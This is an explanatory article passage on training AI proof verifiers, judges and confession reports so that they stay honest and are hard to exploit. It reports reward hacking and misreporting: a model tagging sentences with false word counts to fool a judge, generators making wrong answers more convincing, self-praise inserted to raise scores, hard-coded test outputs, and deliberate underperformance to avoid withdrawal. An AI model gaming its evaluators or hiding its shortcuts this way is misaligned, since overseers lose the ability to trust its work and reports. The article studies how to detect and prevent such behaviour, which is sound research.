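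To close this loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts grade the verifier's written analyses and used the grades to train a meta-verifier, which checks whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. They multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so an invented fault could cancel the reward for a correct score.

The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores stayed equally accurate. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the verifier was trained to score well with the same meta-verifier that graded the analyses.

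*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 888 expert-annotated proofs and provides further evidence that the loophole is real. The models often rejected flawed proofs for wrong or incomplete reasons. When a correct verdict counted only if the reason was also sound, the average true negative rate fell by 12.3 points. For GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, it fell from 73.3% to 55.1%.

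### Rewarding an honest self-assessment

The proof generator had the same weakness as other self-reviewers. When it wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the separate verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore required it to score its own proof and rewarded the two parts separately:

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score

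The proof score comes from the verifier. The self-assessment score is the grade for the written analysis multiplied by 1 minus the difference between the generator's score and the verifier's. The table assumes full marks for every analysis that matches the verifier's verdict.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 (honest) | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1.00 |
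| 0 (fatally flawed) | 0 (admits the flaw) | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 (fatally flawed) | 1 (claims it is correct) | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 (admits the errors) | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 1 (correct) | 0 (calls it flawed) | 0.76 + 0 = 0.76 |

Once the proof is written, the generator scores highest by assessing it accurately. It gains nothing by deliberately writing a bad proof and reporting its flaws, because a correct proof scores at least 0.76 however badly the generator assesses it. The best strategy is to find the flaws, fix as many as possible, and report the rest.

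However, the formula measures honesty by agreement with the verifier, so it can reward a false claim when the verifier is wrong. If the verifier misses a fatal flaw and scores the proof 1, a generator that claims the proof is correct earns 1.00, while one that admits the flaw earns 0.76.

A single model eventually served as both verifier and generator, though each role kept its own training objective. In each training round, the developers trained the verifier first and used it as the starting point for the generator. From the second round on, the verifier started from a model that combined both skills.

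Human labels were important at the start. Experts scored the first proofs and the verifier's analyses, and in later rounds they labelled new proofs with the help of the verifier's reports. In the last two rounds, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyses each proof many times.
2. If an analysis reports a fault, the meta-verifier examines it several times, and the majority decides whether the analysis is valid.
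3. If enough valid analyses give the proof its lowest score, that score becomes the label.
4. If no analysis reports a fault that the meta-verifier confirms, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to an expert or are dropped.

Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. The strength of the final results depends on who graded them.

| Result | Graded by |
|---|---|
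| Better than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems | Its own verifier |
| Proofs of olympiad shortlist problems improve over repeated revisions | Its own verifier |
| Five of six problems solved at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | Experts |
| 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition | Experts |

The comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini favours the DeepSeek generator because it was trained to satisfy the verifier that graded all three. The competition results are much stronger evidence. In the competitions, the system wrote 64 proofs per problem, analysed each 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. The fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 analyses. On the others, the generator typically identified the real faults in its proofs. These results come from the whole system, so they don't show how much the 0.24 weight on honesty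 contributed.

### Learning from a judge that has seen the answer

Expert grades for written feedback are expensive. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, replaced them with reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in a plausible solution can often find it by comparing the solution with a correct one. Their method works as follows:

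1. A generator attempts a problem.
2. A teacher, which is the verifier model with the reference solution added to its prompt, reviews the attempt.
3. A student, the same model without the reference, writes its own review. Training moves the student's word choices closer to those the teacher would make at each point.
4. The student also earns a reward if its verdict on the attempt is correct.

After training, the student works without reference solutions. It reviews an attempt, the generator revises it, and the cycle repeats for up to 20 rounds. The main experiments used Qwen3-8B in both roles. On science questions that the model had never solved in preliminary attempts, the results were as follows:

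| Verifier | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.5% |
| Untrained | 2.1% |
| Trained with references | 21.0% |

The gains on mathematics were smaller. On hard problems that the model could occasionally solve, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one.

Rewarding the verifier only for correct verdicts helped very little. This is a limit of separate objectives, because the generator can't learn what to fix from a verdict alone. To measure the value of the feedback, Wu and Raghunathan supplied the true verdict in every round and varied only the comments. Compared with a bare statement that the solution was wrong, comments from an untrained verifier added 5.2 points on the hard problems, and comments from the trained verifier added another 3.2.

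One attempt to use the meta-verifier approach from DeepSeekMath-V2 had little effect. It wasn't a full replication, because GPT-5.2 replaced DeepSeek's meta-verifier and the verifier being trained was much smaller than DeepSeek's.

In a further experiment, the researchers froze the trained verifier and trained the generator to use its feedback. The generator's reward depended on whether its final answer was correct, not on the verifier's assessment. Its first-attempt accuracy on the hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even with no verifier present. More of the usual training produced no gain. The same starting generator got most of the first-attempt improvement when it reviewed its own work during this training instead of using the trained verifier. Averaged over both levels of difficulty, its first-attempt accuracy was 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained verifier. The difference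 was larger after 20 rounds of revision, at 39.4% compared with 43.3%.

This arrangement suits an agent whose developer has a set of hidden tests for its training tasks, since the reward can come from those tests while the evaluator gives advice. However, the method hasn't been tested on code, and it needs reference solutions for training.

### Confessions

An agent may be able to identify a shortcut it took but get no reward for reporting it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to write a confession after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the model should have followed, states whether it followed each one, and reports any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheated therefore keeps its reward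 for the answer and can get more for admitting that it cheated.

On tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. If this is a share of all responses, as OpenAI's definition suggests, the share of violations it failed to confess was higher.

In one experiment, the model had to write sentences with exact word counts, and the judge scoring them was bad at counting. The model learned to put "(12)" after a sentence whether or not it had twelve words, and the judge increasingly accepted this. The same judge also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures.

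*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the confession reward may be harder to exploit. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling its grader, cheating earns more on average. If a false confession also has a 50% chance of succeeding, an honest confession earns more as long as the judge recognises it more than half the time. This should be easy, because a model that cheated can point to the line where it did so. The argument depends on the truth being easier to support than a lie, which may not hold for every task.

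Their follow-up used an improved training run and compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, it became more likely to say so and to mark the relevant instruction as broken. Results appeared to get worse on one test, in which models deliberately underperform to avoid being withdrawn from use. Most of these cases were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but didn't give its reason.

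Confessions are better at revealing shortcuts than misunderstandings. An agent that hard-coded the expected outputs of its tests could admit it without penalty, but an agent that mistakenly thinks touching intervals don't overlap would sincerely report that `merge` meets the specification. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from this kind of confusion. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* also warns that using confessions to train away bad behaviour could make them less reliable, since a model could avoid the penalty by hiding what it did.

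### Objections to separate objectives

The experiments above suggest that training an evaluator on a separate objective can keep it from becoming too lenient, but it can still fail in several ways.

Trusted labels are scarce, and an evaluator trained on a few of them may not generalise. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers tuned a judge's prompt on 15 software projects until it agreed exactly with human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 projects, exact agreement was 51.9%. But a moderate number of well-chosen labels can be enough. Kong and colleagues trained a proof verifier with about 2,000 expert annotations, and their complete system substantially outperformed GPT-5.5 on a held-out set.

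Developers can get more labels from reference solutions, trusted tests (as in CURE), or DeepSeek's automatic procedure. DeepSeek's procedure labels a proof as correct when repeated analyses find no confirmed fault, so it mislabels a flawed proof if every analysis misses the flaw. Experts should keep checking a sample of the automatic labels, especially those that mark a proof as correct.

The evaluator can also exploit its own objective, for example by inventing faults. If most of the training examples are wrong, it can score well by rejecting everything. Kong and colleagues faced a similar problem because most of the difficult proofs they had selected were flawed. They had models repair some of these proofs using the experts' corrections, which added about 1,200 correct examples.

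A meta-verifier helps with invented faults, but it is another model that might be fooled. It is safer to make the evaluator report faults in a form that a program can check. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for images by having the verifier draw a box around each error and using a simple rule to measure its overlap with the correct box. The resulting verifiers were about as accurate as those trained with a second model grading their written explanations. Separate rewards for the verdict and the location also worked better than a combined reward, which gave no credit for locating an error unless the verdict was right. For code, an evaluator could supply an input on which the program fails and cite the requirement it violates. Running the code on that input can confirm the output, but someone still has to judge whether the requirement means what the evaluator claims.

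A separate objective doesn't make the evaluator's mistakes independent of the generator's. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to satisfy its own judgments on school mathematics, while preventing it from reasoning at length before answering. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A frozen copy of the original judge also accepted more of the wrong answers, so the model had learned to make its mistakes more convincing. Judges from other model families also accepted more wrong answers. Even when judges from three families all had to agree, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers, up from 44% before training.

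The judge's false acceptance rate was 71.9% when it was told to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the candidate's. In a related version, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate, and Zhou used its verdicts as the training reward. The judge then accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, but this reliable reward did not by itself improve the generator's accuracy.

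This method also requires a judge that can solve the task. The judge in the mathematics experiment solved 93% of the problems. On programming tasks, committing first helped the larger judges but made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Committing first wouldn't help with `merge` if the judge interpreted "overlapping" the same way as the generator.

A generator may eventually outgrow a frozen judge, but it can exploit the judge before then. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators on school mathematics with frozen judges, most of them larger than the generator. The table shows a 0.5-billion-parameter generator before and after 150 training steps.

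| Size of judge | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

Better judges were harder to fool, but none clearly improved the small generator. Rewards based on the true answers didn't clearly help it either, so the best judge may not be the reason for its lack of progress. The same rewards raised a larger generator's accuracy by 5.4 points. Dash and colleagues got large gains from frozen judges, perhaps because their judges were more capable and their checklists covered simpler requirements.

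Generators can also learn tricks that work on a particular judge. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model that predicted the results of an agent's actions learned to insert praise for its own predictions, which raised its score without making the predictions more accurate. The developers then gave such praise no credit in the parts of the output with a definite right answer.

The usual approach is to keep training the judge on the generator's latest work. DeepSeekMath-V2 alternates between the two roles, and *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) describes RL-Tango, which trains a generator and a verifier together. Another option is to use a larger judge. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges larger than the generator continued to improve results in creative writing, but also notes that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set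 of answers can poorly predict how useful it is in training.

Developers should test the evaluator on fresh samples from the generator throughout training, using labels withheld from both models. If the evaluator accepts a growing share of the samples while the share that is correct stays flat, developers should stop and retrain the evaluator.
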